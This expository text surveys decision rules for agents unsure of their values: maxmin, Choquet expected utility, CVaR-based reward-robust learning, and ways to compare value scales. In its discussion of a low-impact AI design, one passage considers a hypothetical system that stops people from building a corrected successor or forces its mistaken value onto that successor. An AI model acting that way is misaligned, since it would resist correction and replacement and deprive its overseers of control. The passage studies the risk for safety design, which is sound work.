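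U converts the evaluations into common units. Suppose someone is unsure whether to value money in proportion to its amount or to its square root, and must choose between a sure $30 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. On the proportional view, the gamble is as good as a sure $50. On the square-root view, its expected value is ½·√100 = 5, so it is as good as a sure $25. If U converts each evaluation into the equivalent sure sum, the gamble scores $25, the lower of the two values, and the person takes the $30.

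Comparing the raw numbers would make the choice depend on an arbitrary unit. If the person multiplied the square-root function by 1,000, the proportional function would give the lower number for both options. The gamble would then have the higher minimum, 50 to 30, even though neither view of money had changed. Converting to dollars prevents this, but only because both views rank more money as better. v1 and v2 rank A and B differently, so they have no common measure of this kind.

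U can also mark some utility functions as less plausible than others. Setting U to infinity for a utility function excludes that function, because its value can never be the lowest. Maccheroni's rule is the special case in which U leaves the expected value unchanged for functions in W and is infinite for all others. U never falls as the expected value rises, so it never reverses a function's ranking of two lotteries.

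The theorem derives U from the agent's own preferences. For a utility function v and a number t, U(t, v) can be defined as the highest score the agent gives to any lottery whose expected value under v is at most t. When t is the expected value of a lottery L under v, L is one of those lotteries, so U(t, v) is at least L's score. By convexity, a straight line can separate L from all the lotteries the agent prefers to it. This line gives a v under which every preferred lottery has a higher expected value than L, so for that v, U(t, v) equals L's score.

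The geometric mean illustrates how much the theorem covers. For positive values x under v1 and y under v2,

√(x·y) = min over w > 0 of ½(w·x + y/w).

An agent that uses the geometric mean therefore acts as if it were unsure how to weight v1 against v2 and always expected the least favourable weights. For (9, 1), those weights come from w = 1/3, which gives ½(3 + 3) = 3. The functions in this family give C different values, such as 3 when w is 1 and 3.75 when w is 2, which is why the rule violates certainty independence.

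This generality limits what the theorem can justify. Every continuous ranking that never places a mixture of two options below both of them has a worst-case representation. This includes averaging, for which the set contains only one function. Finding such a representation shows that the agent's preferences are convex, but not that the agent has several specifications in mind or a good reason to fear the worst of them.

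### What the worst case guarantees

The practical argument for maxmin is a guarantee. Suppose the agent uses the plain minimum over a set V of specifications, and the correct one, v*, belongs to V. Then for any option x,

E[v*(x)] ≥ min over v in V of E[v(x)].

An option's true expected value is at least as high as the score the agent reports, and maxmin chooses the option with the highest score. In the running example, this guaranteed minimum is 3, whichever specification is correct. An averaging agent has no such guarantee. If A were worth 10 under v1 instead of 5, an averaging agent with equal credences would choose A over C and get nothing if v2 were correct.

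The guarantee also covers some specifications that are not on the list. If v* is a weighted average of members of V, its expected value is the same weighted average of their expected values, so it cannot be below the lowest of them. If v* differs from some member of V by at most 0.1 for every outcome, the guaranteed minimum drops by at most 0.1.

A range of credences gives a weaker guarantee, because an option's score is a floor on its average value at any reasonable credence, not on its value under the correct specification. With credences from 0.2 to 0.8, A scores 1, so the agent would choose it over an option worth 0.9 under both specifications, even though A is worth 0 if v2 is correct.

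The guarantee holds only if the set contains the truth, and the axioms don't ensure that it does. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the set from the agent's preferences alone. Gilboa and Schmeidler also suggest another reading, in which the set consists of the possible distributions in a statistical problem. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended the rule in 1950 for cases where a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". On the statistical reading, evidence or argument must show that the set is large enough to contain the truth.

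Adding a specification to the set can lower an option's worst-case score but never raise it. For example, a v3 that values C at −1 would reduce C's score from 3 to −1. A designer who adds specifications until the set almost certainly includes the correct one may find that no option has a worthwhile worst-case score.

### A low-impact AI

Jessica Taylor's 2015 post, the source of options A, B and C, proposes using maxmin to build an AI system that has little impact on the world. Its designers would not know which utility function is correct but would know a set that contains it. They would set the value of immediate shutdown to zero under every function, and the system would choose the policy with the highest minimum expected utility across the set. It would therefore choose a policy other than shutdown only if that policy's expected utility was not negative under any function in the set.

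The system must also know which world it is in. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the first, a policy would gain 10 under v1 and lose 5 under v2, and in the second it would lose 5 under v1 and gain 10 under v2. Not knowing which world is real, the system expects a gain of 2.5 under each function and approves the policy. Whichever world is real, the policy loses 5 under one of the functions. Uncertainty about worlds therefore has the same effect as a coin toss between two harmful policies.

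Taylor's remedy is to calculate every expected value from a set of observations that identify the real world. The designers would have to include everything relevant they know, but they cannot write down all their memories. The system would also need to estimate what would happen without it, including the chance that people later build a beneficial AI.

The proposal can leave the system with nothing to do. Suppose the designers cannot tell whether some change, such as a larger population, is good or bad, so they include both a value function v and its opposite, −v. Any policy that gains 3 under v loses 3 under −v, so its worst-case score is −3 or lower. The system can only shut down or choose policies that are neutral under v. The same can happen without exact opposites. By the minimax theorem, a system that can randomise over its policies can do no better than shutting down whenever some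 weighted average of the functions ranks no policy above shutdown. The functions v and −v meet this condition because their equally weighted average is zero for every policy.

A single mistaken function can also determine every choice. A commenter on the post warned that if one function's scores were far below the others, the system would neglect the rest. Someone replied that setting the score for shutdown to zero mostly prevents this, but that one function's score might still be much harder to raise than the others and take up most of the resources.

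For example, suppose each unit of resources raises v1 or v2 by 1 but raises v3 by only 0.01. With 102 units, the highest possible minimum is 1, which requires one unit each for v1 and v2 and 100 units for v3. If v3 is a mistake, the system has wasted 98% of its resources. The correct function still reaches 1, but the system could have raised both v1 and v2 to 51. Commenters suggested a softer minimum, or a rule that starts close to a sum and approaches maxmin as the system's resources grow.

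The same reader objected that if the system predicts that people will notice the error and build a successor without v3, it has a reason to stop them or to make the successor keep v3. The reply was that the baseline already includes people building that successor. Interfering would make things worse than the baseline under the successor's utility function, so the system would not interfere if that function is in its set. The protection therefore depends on the same condition as the guarantee, and fails if the designers left out the function that people later adopt.

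Taylor also considers how to make the system both useful and willing to shut down. The designers could add a small multiple of the expected value of some goal u to the minimum, so that the system pursues u cautiously. But if the system lowers some of the other functions while pursuing u and then learns that u was wrong, maximising the minimum may require it to repair the damage instead of shutting down. A small multiple limits the expected damage, but designers who do not trust the system's calculations would rather it shut down.

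### Worst cases over hypotheses about the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, applies the same rule to uncertainty about the world. A standard Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a convex set of probability distributions, and the agent scores a policy by its lowest expected utility over the set. Such a hypothesis can specify, for instance, that every second digit in a sequence is 0 without assigning probabilities to the other digits.

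The theory is meant for agents too small to model their whole environment, so every distribution they can describe in full is wrong. A set of distributions can still contain the correct one even if the agent has understood only part of the pattern, and the policy's true expected utility is then at least as high as its score. The utility function is fixed in this basic form, so the agent guards against being wrong about what will happen but not about what is valuable.

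## Choquet expected utility and non-additive weights

An agent that uses maxmin can be cautious about values but cannot prefer to gamble on them. Choquet expected utility, which David Schmeidler set out in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989), allows both. It gives a weight to every set of specifications, and the weights of v1 and v2 need not add up to 1. If they add up to less than 1, the agent hedges, and if they add up to more than 1, it prefers to gamble on one specification.

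### Capacities and the Choquet integral

A capacity ν assigns a weight from 0 to 1 to each set of specifications. The empty set gets 0, the set of all specifications gets 1, and adding a specification to a set never lowers its weight. A probability distribution is a capacity that is additive, meaning that the weight of the union of two disjoint sets is the sum of their weights.

An agent cannot put these weights into the expected utility formula in place of probabilities because, as Hill notes, it would sometimes prefer an option that does worse in every state. Suppose v1 and v2 each have a weight of 0.3, and the set containing both has a weight of 1. Option D is worth 2 under both, so it would score 2. An option worth 3.1 under v1 and 3 under v2 would score 0.3·3.1 + 0.3·3 = 1.83, although both specifications rank it above D.

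The Choquet integral avoids this by adding up an option's value in layers. For two specifications, the agent starts with the lower value, which it gets whichever specification is correct. It then adds the difference between the two values, multiplied by the weight of the specification that gives the higher value. With weights of 0.3, A scores 0 + 0.3·(5 − 0) = 1.5. C is worth 3 under both specifications, so it has no second layer and scores 3 whatever the weights are.

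| Option | Value profile | Weights of 0.3 | Weights of 0.5 | Weights of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| B | (0, 5) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| C | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fair toss between A and B | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Weights of 0.5 give ordinary averaging. With weights of 0.3, the agent strictly prefers the toss to A or B. With weights of 0.7, it ranks A and B above even C and would give up as much as 1 unit of value to avoid the toss.

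With more specifications there are more layers. If an option's values from highest to lowest are x1, x2, …, xn, its score is

ν(S1)·(x1 − x2) + ν(S2)·(x2 − x3) + … + ν(Sn)·xn,

where Si is the set of the i specifications that value the option most highly. Suppose there are three specifications, each single one has a weight of 0.2 and each pair has 0.5. An option worth (6, 3, 1) is worth at least 1 under all three, at least 3 under v1 and v2, and 6 under v1 alone. It scores

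1·1 + 0.5·(3 − 1) + 0.2·(6 − 3) = 2.6,

compared with an average of 3.33. Collecting the terms gives 0.2·6 + 0.3·3 + 0.5·1, so the agent puts half the total weight on whichever specification values the option least.

A capacity can also make an agent cautious about some options and bold about others. If each single specification has a weight of 0.4 and each pair has 0.6, then (6, 0, 0) scores 2.4, above its average of 2, while (6, 6, 0) scores 3.6, below its average of 4. Some people's bets follow this pattern. Hill reports that people tend to avoid the urn with unknown proportions when there are two colours but to bet on it when there are ten.

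### Independence among comonotonic options

Two options are comonotonic if switching from one specification to another never raises the value of one option while lowering the value of the other. A and C are comonotonic because C has the same value under both specifications. A and B are not, because switching from v1 to v2 lowers the value of A and raises the value of B.

In *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, Schmeidler weakens independence to comonotonic independence, which applies only to comonotonic acts. If f, g and h are pairwise comonotonic and the agent prefers f to g, it must also prefer a mixture of f and h to a mixture of g and h in the same proportions. A complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic ranking that satisfies this axiom, and is not indifferent among all acts, orders acts by their Choquet expected utility with respect to a unique capacity.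 As with maxmin, the outcomes must be amounts of value on a common scale.

The restriction exists because comonotonic options cannot hedge one another. With weights of 0.3, A ranks equally with a certain 1.5 units. If the agent mixes each half and half with (4, 1), which like A does better under v1 than under v2, it gets (4.5, 0.5) and (2.75, 1.25), which both score 1.7. If it mixes each with B, the mixture with A scores 2.5 and the mixture with the certain amount scores only 1.5. The mixture with A scores higher because B makes up for A's weakness under v2, which the certain amount doesn't share.

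On a graph of value under v1 against value under v2, the agent's indifference lines are straight on each side of the diagonal where the two values are equal, and bend where they cross it. An agent that gives each specification a weight of 0.3 averages an option's two values, using a credence in v1 of 0.3 when the option's value is higher under v1 and 0.7 when it is higher under v2. The agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser when all its options lie on the same side of the diagonal.

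Constant options are comonotonic with every option, so, as Ghirardato and colleagues point out, the certainty independence axiom behind maxmin weakens independence further than Schmeidler's comonotonic independence does. Maxmin adds uncertainty aversion, which comonotonic independence does not require.

### Convex capacities and their cores

A capacity is convex if, for any two sets E and F,

ν(E ∪ F) + ν(E ∩ F) ≥ ν(E) + ν(F).

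With two specifications, this means the weights add up to at most 1. The core of a capacity is the set of probability distributions that give every set a probability at least as large as its weight. If v1 and v2 each have a weight of 0.3, the core contains every credence in v1 from 0.3 to 0.7.

When the capacity is convex, an option's Choquet score equals its lowest average over the core. For A, both are 0.3·5 = 1.5. Maxmin over credences from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore ranks options the same way as weights of 0.3, and neither the agent nor an observer could tell from its choices which rule it follows. When the weights are 0.7, the core is empty, because two credences of at least 0.7 cannot add up to 1. An agent with these weights scores each option at its highest average over credences from 0.3 to 0.7.

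Choquet expected utility thus includes rules that maxmin does not. With two specifications, every maxmin rule is also a Choquet rule, because any range of credences corresponds to a convex capacity. With three, maxmin includes rules that no capacity can reproduce. Suppose the agent is sure that v1 and v3 are equally likely, but knows only that the credence in v2 is between 0.2 and 0.6. At the ends of this range, its credences in (v1, v2, v3) are (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2).

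| Option | Average at (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | Average at (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | Maxmin score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0) | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Even mixture, (6, 3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first two options are comonotonic, so a Choquet rule that gave them these scores would have to score the mixture halfway between them, at 2.4. Maxmin scores it at 3 because the two options do badly at opposite ends of the range. Replacing the range with a capacity that gives each set its lowest probability in the range would admit credences that the agent had ruled out. The core of that capacity also contains (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which makes v3 twice as likely as v1. A capacity records only the lowest probability of each set and omits any other relationship between the credences.

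### Distorted probabilities

One way to obtain a capacity is to start with ordinary credences and distort them. This is the idea behind rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982 for lotteries with known probabilities, and behind the philosopher Lara Buchak's more recent theory of risk-weighted expected utility. If an option's outcomes from worst to best are x1 to xn, a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* gives its value as

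REU = Σ r(Pi)·(u(xi) − u(xi−1)),

where Pi is the probability of getting xi or something better, and the first term is just u(x1). The function r runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. In Easwaran's *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026), the weight on an outcome likewise depends on both its own probability and the probability of getting something strictly better.

The formula is a Choquet integral in which a set's capacity is r applied to its total probability. If r(p) = p², an even chance has a weight of 0.25, so A scores 1.25 at equal credences. An agent with weights of 0.3 could have equal credences and a function with r(0.5) = 0.3. Unlike the caution that comes from taking the square root of each amount of value, this caution disappears when the agent becomes certain of v1, because r(1) = 1 and the agent then maximises v1's expected value.

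Whether this agent wants to toss a coin depends on which probabilities it distorts. It could calculate each option's expected value under v1 and v2, then distort only its credences. Or it could follow Buchak's formula literally and distort the overall probability of each amount of value, including the part that comes from the coin. The table compares the two methods for r(p) = p² and equal credences.

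| Option | Distorting credences only | Distorting all probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Fair toss between A and B | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| D | 2 | 2 |
| An option worth (8, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Fair toss between D and (8, 0) | 2 | 1.5 |

An agent that distorts all probabilities has no reason to toss a coin between A and B. It strictly dislikes tossing between D and the option worth (8, 0), so it still violates independence. It also violates the Pareto condition, because it ranks D above the toss between A and B even though both specifications value the toss more highly. An agent that distorts only its credences satisfies the Pareto condition here, but it must treat a credence of one half in v1 differently from a fair coin.

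Hill calls this source dependence. Without it, a theory of distorted probabilities cannot explain why people who think each colour is equally likely in both of Ellsberg's urns prefer the known urn to the unknown one. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (Laeven and Stadje, 2023) replaces the preference for randomising with a preference for diversifying, as in a compromise such as C.

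Risk-weighting also offers some protection against unlikely specifications with huge stakes. Suppose again that the agent has a credence of 0.001 in v3, under which D is worth 10,000 and C is worth nothing. Averaging selects D. With r(p) = p², D scores 2.01 and C scores 2.99, so the agent chooses C. But if D is worth a million under v3, the agent chooses D again. Baker (2024) accordingly argues in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that Buchak's theory still has serious difficulty with tiny probabilities of enormous value. Caution also makes threats more influential. If v3 instead assigns C a huge negative value, that disaster gets a weight of 1 − 0.999², or about 0.002, which is twice the agent's credence in v3.

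### Conditional value at risk over reward functions

Researchers in machine learning have used a rule of this kind to train agents that are unsure of their reward function. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, comes from finance, where it is also called expected shortfall. It is the average of an option's values over the worst part of a probability distribution, such as the worst 5%. Laeven and Stadje give the matching distortion. If t is the share of probability in the tail, a set E with probability p(E) gets the weight

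ν(E) = max(0, p(E) − (1 − t)) / t.

A set of favourable specifications gets weight only to the extent that it falls in the tail. At equal credences and t = 5/7, v1 and v2 each get a weight of 0.3, so the agent is the same cautious one as before. If t is one half or less, each gets a weight of 0 and the rule becomes plain maxmin.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply CVaR to an agent that learns from demonstrations. Many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations, so the agent uses Bayesian inference to obtain a posterior distribution over them. The method, BROIL, then chooses the policy π that maximises

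λ·E[value of π] + (1 − λ)·CVaR[value of π],

where the value of π under each reward function is its expected return. Setting λ to 1 gives averaging, and setting it to 0 considers only the tail. Every setting in between is also a Choquet rule, whose capacity is the corresponding blend of the credences and the CVaR weights. With 2,000 equally weighted reward functions and a 5% tail, CVaR averages the policy's returns under the 100 that value it least.

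To make this practical, Brown and colleagues use another formula for CVaR:

CVaR = max over σ of (σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / t),

where X is the policy's value and σ acts as a cutoff for the tail. For A with t = 5/7, the best cutoff is 5. The average shortfall below it is 2.5, so CVaR is 5 − 2.5/(5/7) = 1.5. The formula turns the search for the best policy into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

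In one test, a factory must decide whether to replace the parts of ageing machines. Replacing parts is expensive. Doing nothing is usually cheap but has a small chance of costing a great deal, especially for old machines. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions and used a 1% tail. With λ = 1, the best policy never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and randomised for those of intermediate age. Its randomising shows a preference for mixing in a working algorithm. In a factory with many machines, though, this has much the same effect as splitting a budget, because a policy that replaces parts with probability one half will replace them in about half of the machines.

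BROIL works only when the agent has a finite number of states and actions and knows how its actions change the state. Javed, Brown and colleagues removed these restrictions in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021). Their method, PG-BROIL, improves a policy gradually and gives extra weight to the reward functions under which the policy currently does worst. They trained a simulated robot to collect rubbish and avoid a grey area, using only three comparisons between demonstrations. PG-BROIL collected an average of 8.4 pieces. A method that maximised the posterior mean reward collected 1.6, because the mean reward for staying in the white area was about as high as for picking up rubbish.

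In another test, no demonstration showed a robot arm entering a certain region, and the inferred reward for being there ranged from −1 to +1. The mean was positive, so the averaging method spent 13.5 steps per episode in the region, compared with 1.7 for PG-BROIL. Caution helped because the experimenters had designed the region to be avoided. If entering it had been beneficial, the averaging method would have done better. Javed and colleagues also reported PG-BROIL's results at the best value of λ, and found that training could become unstable near λ = 0. In a navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 did worse than the one trained with λ = 0.2 on both average return and CVaR.

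*Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) replaces CVaR with value at risk, the highest value that a policy reaches with at least a chosen probability. Value at risk is also a Choquet rule, but its capacity need not be convex, so it can penalise hedging. Suppose three specifications are equally likely and the chosen probability is 60%. Options worth (5, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 5) both score 5, but an even mixture is worth (2.5, 5, 2.5) and scores 2.5. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recalculates CVaR from the current posterior as the agent learns about its rewards, so the agent becomes less cautious as the posterior narrows.

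For language models, *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) blends performance under a main reward model with worst-case performance over a set of alternatives. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a use of CVaR that takes the tail over a model's sampled answers, all scored by the same reward model, which protects against an unlucky answer but not against the wrong reward model. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) randomises without pessimism. In a simple test task, its policy spread its actions over the optima of the different reward functions in proportion to their weights.

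### Ignorance about how a history continues

The Choquet integral also appears in the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and maximises its expected total reward. Some of these hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Theorists usually interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of death.

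Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose interpreting the missing probability as complete ignorance about what happens next. The core then contains every way of distributing that probability among the possible continuations, and the Choquet integral uses the worst one. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation brings no further reward. This has the same value as death, so the Choquet integral gives AIXI's standard value function.

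The interpretations diverge when every reward is positive. In one of their examples, an agent can safely take 1 unit of reward per step, or try for 2 units with an even chance each time that the history ends. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous one's. The safe policy is worth 1. If ending means death, the risky policy is worth 2/3. But if ending means only that predictions stop, and the lowest possible reward is 1 per step, the risky policy is worth 4/3, so the agent should choose it.

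Wyeth and Hutter also replace AIXI's reward with a general utility function, but their agent is certain of that function, and its ambiguity concerns only how histories continue. They add that treating missing probability as ignorance does "not inherently justify pessimism", so their argument gives an agent with several value specifications no independent reason to choose low weights.

### Choosing and maintaining the weights

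An agent that averages over n specifications needs n − 1 independent credences. A general capacity needs 2^n − 2 weights, because only the weights of the empty set and the full set are fixed. That is 2 weights for two specifications, 6 for three and 1,022 for ten. BROIL can handle 2,000 reward functions only because it derives all the weights from the posterior, λ and the size of the tail.

Another remedy is to allow interactions only between pairs. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), which uses Choquet integrals in image classifiers, attributes this restriction to Michel Grabisch's work in 1997. It reduces the number of free weights for ten specifications to 54. *BACQ* (2024), a proposal for scoring quantum computers on several criteria, writes the result as a weighted sum of the values plus weighted minimums and maximums of pairs. For v1 and v2, the cautious agent's score is

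0.3·v1 + 0.3·v2 + 0.4·min(v1, v2).

Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the agent with weights of 0.7. The restriction leaves out interactions among three or more specifications.

The weights also depend on how the agent divides up its specifications. Suppose it discovers that v1 has two versions that agree about all the current options. To keep its ranking, it must give the two versions together the 0.3 that v1 had. Its old weights do not determine the other four new weights, such as the weight of one version together with v2. If it used the earlier pattern of 0.2 for each single specification and 0.5 for each pair, A would score 2.5 and B would score 1, although nothing about A or B had changed. Averaging avoids this because the credences of the two versions must add up to v1's old credence. Distorted credences also avoid it because the weight of a set depends only on its total credence.

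Finally, the agent must compare levels of value across specifications as well as differences. Suppose we add 10 to every v2 number. Every average at equal credences rises by 5, so an averaging agent still chooses C. But the cautious agent, with weights of 0.3, switches to A, which now has the profile (5, 10) and scores 6.5, while C has (3, 13) and scores 6. It switches because v2's number is now higher than v1's for every option, so it always puts a weight of 0.7 on v1.

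## Comparing value scales and minimising regret

A utility function's zero and unit are arbitrary, so shifting or rescaling all of v2's utilities does not change how v2 ranks lotteries. But either change can affect the choices of an agent that combines v2 with v1, depending on the rule it uses to combine them.

### Levels and units

Suppose we subtract 10 from every v2 number. A becomes (5, −10), B (0, −5), C (3, −7) and D (2, −8). An averaging agent still chooses C, but a maxmin agent now ignores v1 and chooses B. If we instead triple the original v2 numbers, B becomes (0, 15) and C becomes (3, 9). An averaging agent now chooses B, which averages 7.5 to C's 6, while a maxmin agent chooses C, whose lowest value is still 3.

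Theorists have compared rules of this kind by the axioms they satisfy since Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951). TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) describes one such axiom, bonus invariance, which requires that the choice stay the same when the same amount is added to or subtracted from the value of every option in one state of the world. Maxmin violates this axiom. The violation is defensible if v2 really implies that every option is dreadful, since the agent then has reason to concentrate on that case, but it is absurd if the 10 units come from an arbitrary choice of zero.

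Riedener distinguishes comparing units, meaning the sizes of differences in value, from comparing levels. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord note in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that averaging needs only units. Maxmin needs levels, and also units if the agent can randomise. For example, with v2 tripled, a lottery that gives A with probability 6/11 and C with probability 5/11 is worth about 4.09 under both specifications, which beats C, whereas no lottery beats C on the original scales.

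The geometric mean requires a fixed zero point for each specification but no common unit. Tripling v2 multiplies every score by √3 and doesn't change the ranking, but adding 10 to v2 makes the agent switch from C, which scores 6.24, to A, which scores 7.07. My Favourite Theory requires neither a zero point nor a common unit, because it doesn't involve comparing the specifications' numbers.

### Choosing a common scale

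Jessica Taylor's low-impact AI sets the value of shutting down at zero under every specification, which fixes the levels but not the units. If shutting down leads to D, the profiles become (3, −2) for A, (−2, 3) for B and (1, 1) for C. Maxmin then selects C, and subtracting 10 from v2 has no effect. But if shutting down leads to B, the profiles are (5, −5) for A, (3, −2) for C and (2, −3) for D, so maxmin selects B. Whoever defines the status quo may therefore determine the outcome.

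Another proposal, which Ted Lockhart suggested for moral theories, rescales every specification to the same range, with 1 for its best option and 0 for its worst. In the running example, v1 and v2 both use the numbers 5, 3, 2 and 0, so the method gives them equal units and undoes any tripling. But the units depend on which options are in the set, which is arbitrary. Suppose we add option E, worth (2, −10). v2's range grows from 5 to 15 while v1's stays at 5, so a v2 unit now counts for a third as much as a v1 unit. In v1's units, A now averages 2.5 and C averages 2, so the agent switches from C to A because of an option it would never choose.

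Equalising ranges separately for each menu also produces cycles. With only two options, each specification gives 1 to the option it ranks higher and 0 to the other, so averaging at equal credences becomes a majority vote. Suppose v1 ranks three options X, Y, Z, v2 ranks them Y, Z, X, and v3 ranks them Z, X, Y. The agent chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that every method that equalises a statistic within each menu can lead to such cycles.

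A series of choices can also leave the agent worse off under every specification. Suppose each of three decisions offers a gain of 1 under two of the specifications and a loss of 3 under the third, with a different specification losing each time. An agent that follows the majority accepts all three and ends up 1 unit worse off under each specification. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that several rules that avoid comparing theories directly have this problem, including one that equalises variance.

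Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to set the scale once, using all the options the agent might face and its prior probability of facing them. This also allows a decision to matter more on one theory than on another, as telling a lie may matter more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian. However, the agent needs probabilities for every decision it could face, and agents with different priors would compare the same two theories differently.

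They also reject equal ranges. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories have equal ranges, lying is as wrong on the second as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the first. Sophie therefore must not lie, even if her credence in the second theory is only 0.000001%.

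The philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned a method that rescales theories so that the gap between the best and the average option is the same in each. This also has odd results. Suppose one theory values 99 options at 1 and the last at 0, while another values the 99 at 0 and the last at 1. The gap is 0.01 on the first theory and 0.99 on the second, so the method enlarges the first theory's differences in value 99 times as much as the second's, even though the second theory only reverses the first's values.

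Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour equal variance, where variance is the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean, to give theories with equal credence equal influence. In one of their arguments, they treat a theory's values as a point and measure its distance from the nearest point where all options have the same value, since a theory with such values would have no influence on the choice. The values v1 gives to A, B, C and D form the point (5, 0, 3, 2), and the nearest such point is (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), at a distance of √13. This distance is proportional to the square root of the variance, so equal distances mean equal variances. But the result depends on how one measures distance. If only the largest gap in any coordinate counts, equal distances mean equal ranges.

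In their other argument, they suppose that an agent gives a theory a little more credence before knowing how the rest of its credence will divide. Each theory should gain the same amount, by its own measure, from the resulting change in decisions. They prove that only equal variance achieves this.

Both arguments depend on the ideal of equal say. Like the fairness of a kidney lottery, that ideal applies more naturally to people than to value specifications. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge this objection and disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. Stuart Armstrong, who worked with them, reports in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that they found no clearly best method.

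### Certainty equivalents

When outcomes are sums of money, the agent can convert each specification's evaluation of a lottery into a certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the specification ranks equal to the lottery. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues study an agent that ranks lotteries by their lowest certainty equivalent. Shifting or rescaling a utility function does not change its certainty equivalents, so the agent does not also have to compare utility levels or units across specifications.

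Preferences that are complete, transitive, continuous and favour more money over less follow this cautious rule exactly when they also satisfy negative certainty independence. Under this axiom, a lottery that is at least as good as a sure sum must remain so after the agent mixes both with any third lottery in the same proportion. Mixing can therefore turn a preference for the sure sum into a preference for the lottery, but not the reverse.

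The axiom allows a common violation of independence. Most people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first pair with every chance of winning divided by four. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce the pattern with two utility functions, x^0.8 and −e^(−0.0002x). Under the second function, the 80% chance is worth 2,904, less than the sure 3,000. For the smaller chances, the first function gives the lower figures, 535 for the 20% chance and 530 for the 25% chance.

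The unit used to compare the two views is still a choice, and it can change the decision. The person unsure whether to value money in proportion to its amount or to its square root earlier took a sure $30 over an even chance of $100. Suppose the person instead measures value in days of holiday, and each day is worth $50 on the proportional view and $10 on the square-root view. The gamble is then worth 1 day on the proportional view and 2.5 days on the square-root view, while the $30 is worth 0.6 days and 3 days. The person now gambles, because the gamble's worst case is 1 day and that of the $30 is 0.6 days.

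v1 and v2 share no yardstick on which more is always better, but both rank C above D, so one could set D at 0 and C at 1 under each. Riedener discusses a similar proposal for moral theories, which would fix the scale with a paradigmatically terrible outcome, such as torture, and a neutral one, such as an empty world. The difficulty is that some theories do not regard those outcomes as terrible or neutral.

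### Rough comparisons

Some philosophers doubt that a common scale would measure anything. John Broome likens averaging the values of total and average utilitarianism to averaging a distance and a speed.

Riedener replies with a case in which refusing to compare seems absurd. An agent has 99.9% credence in a utilitarianism that counts all welfare and 0.1% in one that counts only human welfare. It can give a vast number of animals long and happy lives by giving one person a pinprick, or spare the person and leave the animals in agony. The happy lives are surely the better choice, although the less probable theory ranks them lower. If the agent's ranking also satisfies transitivity, independence, continuity and the Pareto condition, then there must be some way to weigh the two theories against each other, which is all Riedener means by calling them comparable. Someone who rejects those conditions,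 such as a defender of My Favourite Theory, can choose the happy lives without comparing the theories in this way.

The argument allows for inexact comparisons. Destroying a painting by Raphael seems worse than giving someone a pinprick and less bad than the First World War, but no amount of suffering seems exactly as bad as destroying the painting. Riedener thinks a theory concerned only with beauty and one concerned only with welfare may be comparable in the same rough way. This is especially plausible if a theory includes claims about how much things matter, for instance about how strongly people should regret a worse outcome.

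A rough comparison may be enough for a decision. If a v2 unit is worth between 0.7 and 1.4 v1 units, then at equal credences C has the highest average throughout that range. If it is worth between 0.5 and 2, A is best at one end and B at the other. The agent then knows that C is better than D but cannot tell which of A, B and C is best.

### Minimax regret

An option's regret under a specification is the difference in value between the best available option and that option. Minimax regret, which goes back to Savage, selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. This is equivalent to setting each specification's zero at the value of its best available option and then applying maxmin. The regrets are 0 and 5 for A, 5 and 0 for B, 2 and 2 for C, and 3 and 3 for D, so the agent chooses C.

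The following table shows which of the four options each rule selects when the agent cannot randomise.

| Rule | Original numbers | 10 subtracted from v2 | v2 tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | C | C | B |
| Maxmin | C | B | C |
| Minimax regret | C | C | B |

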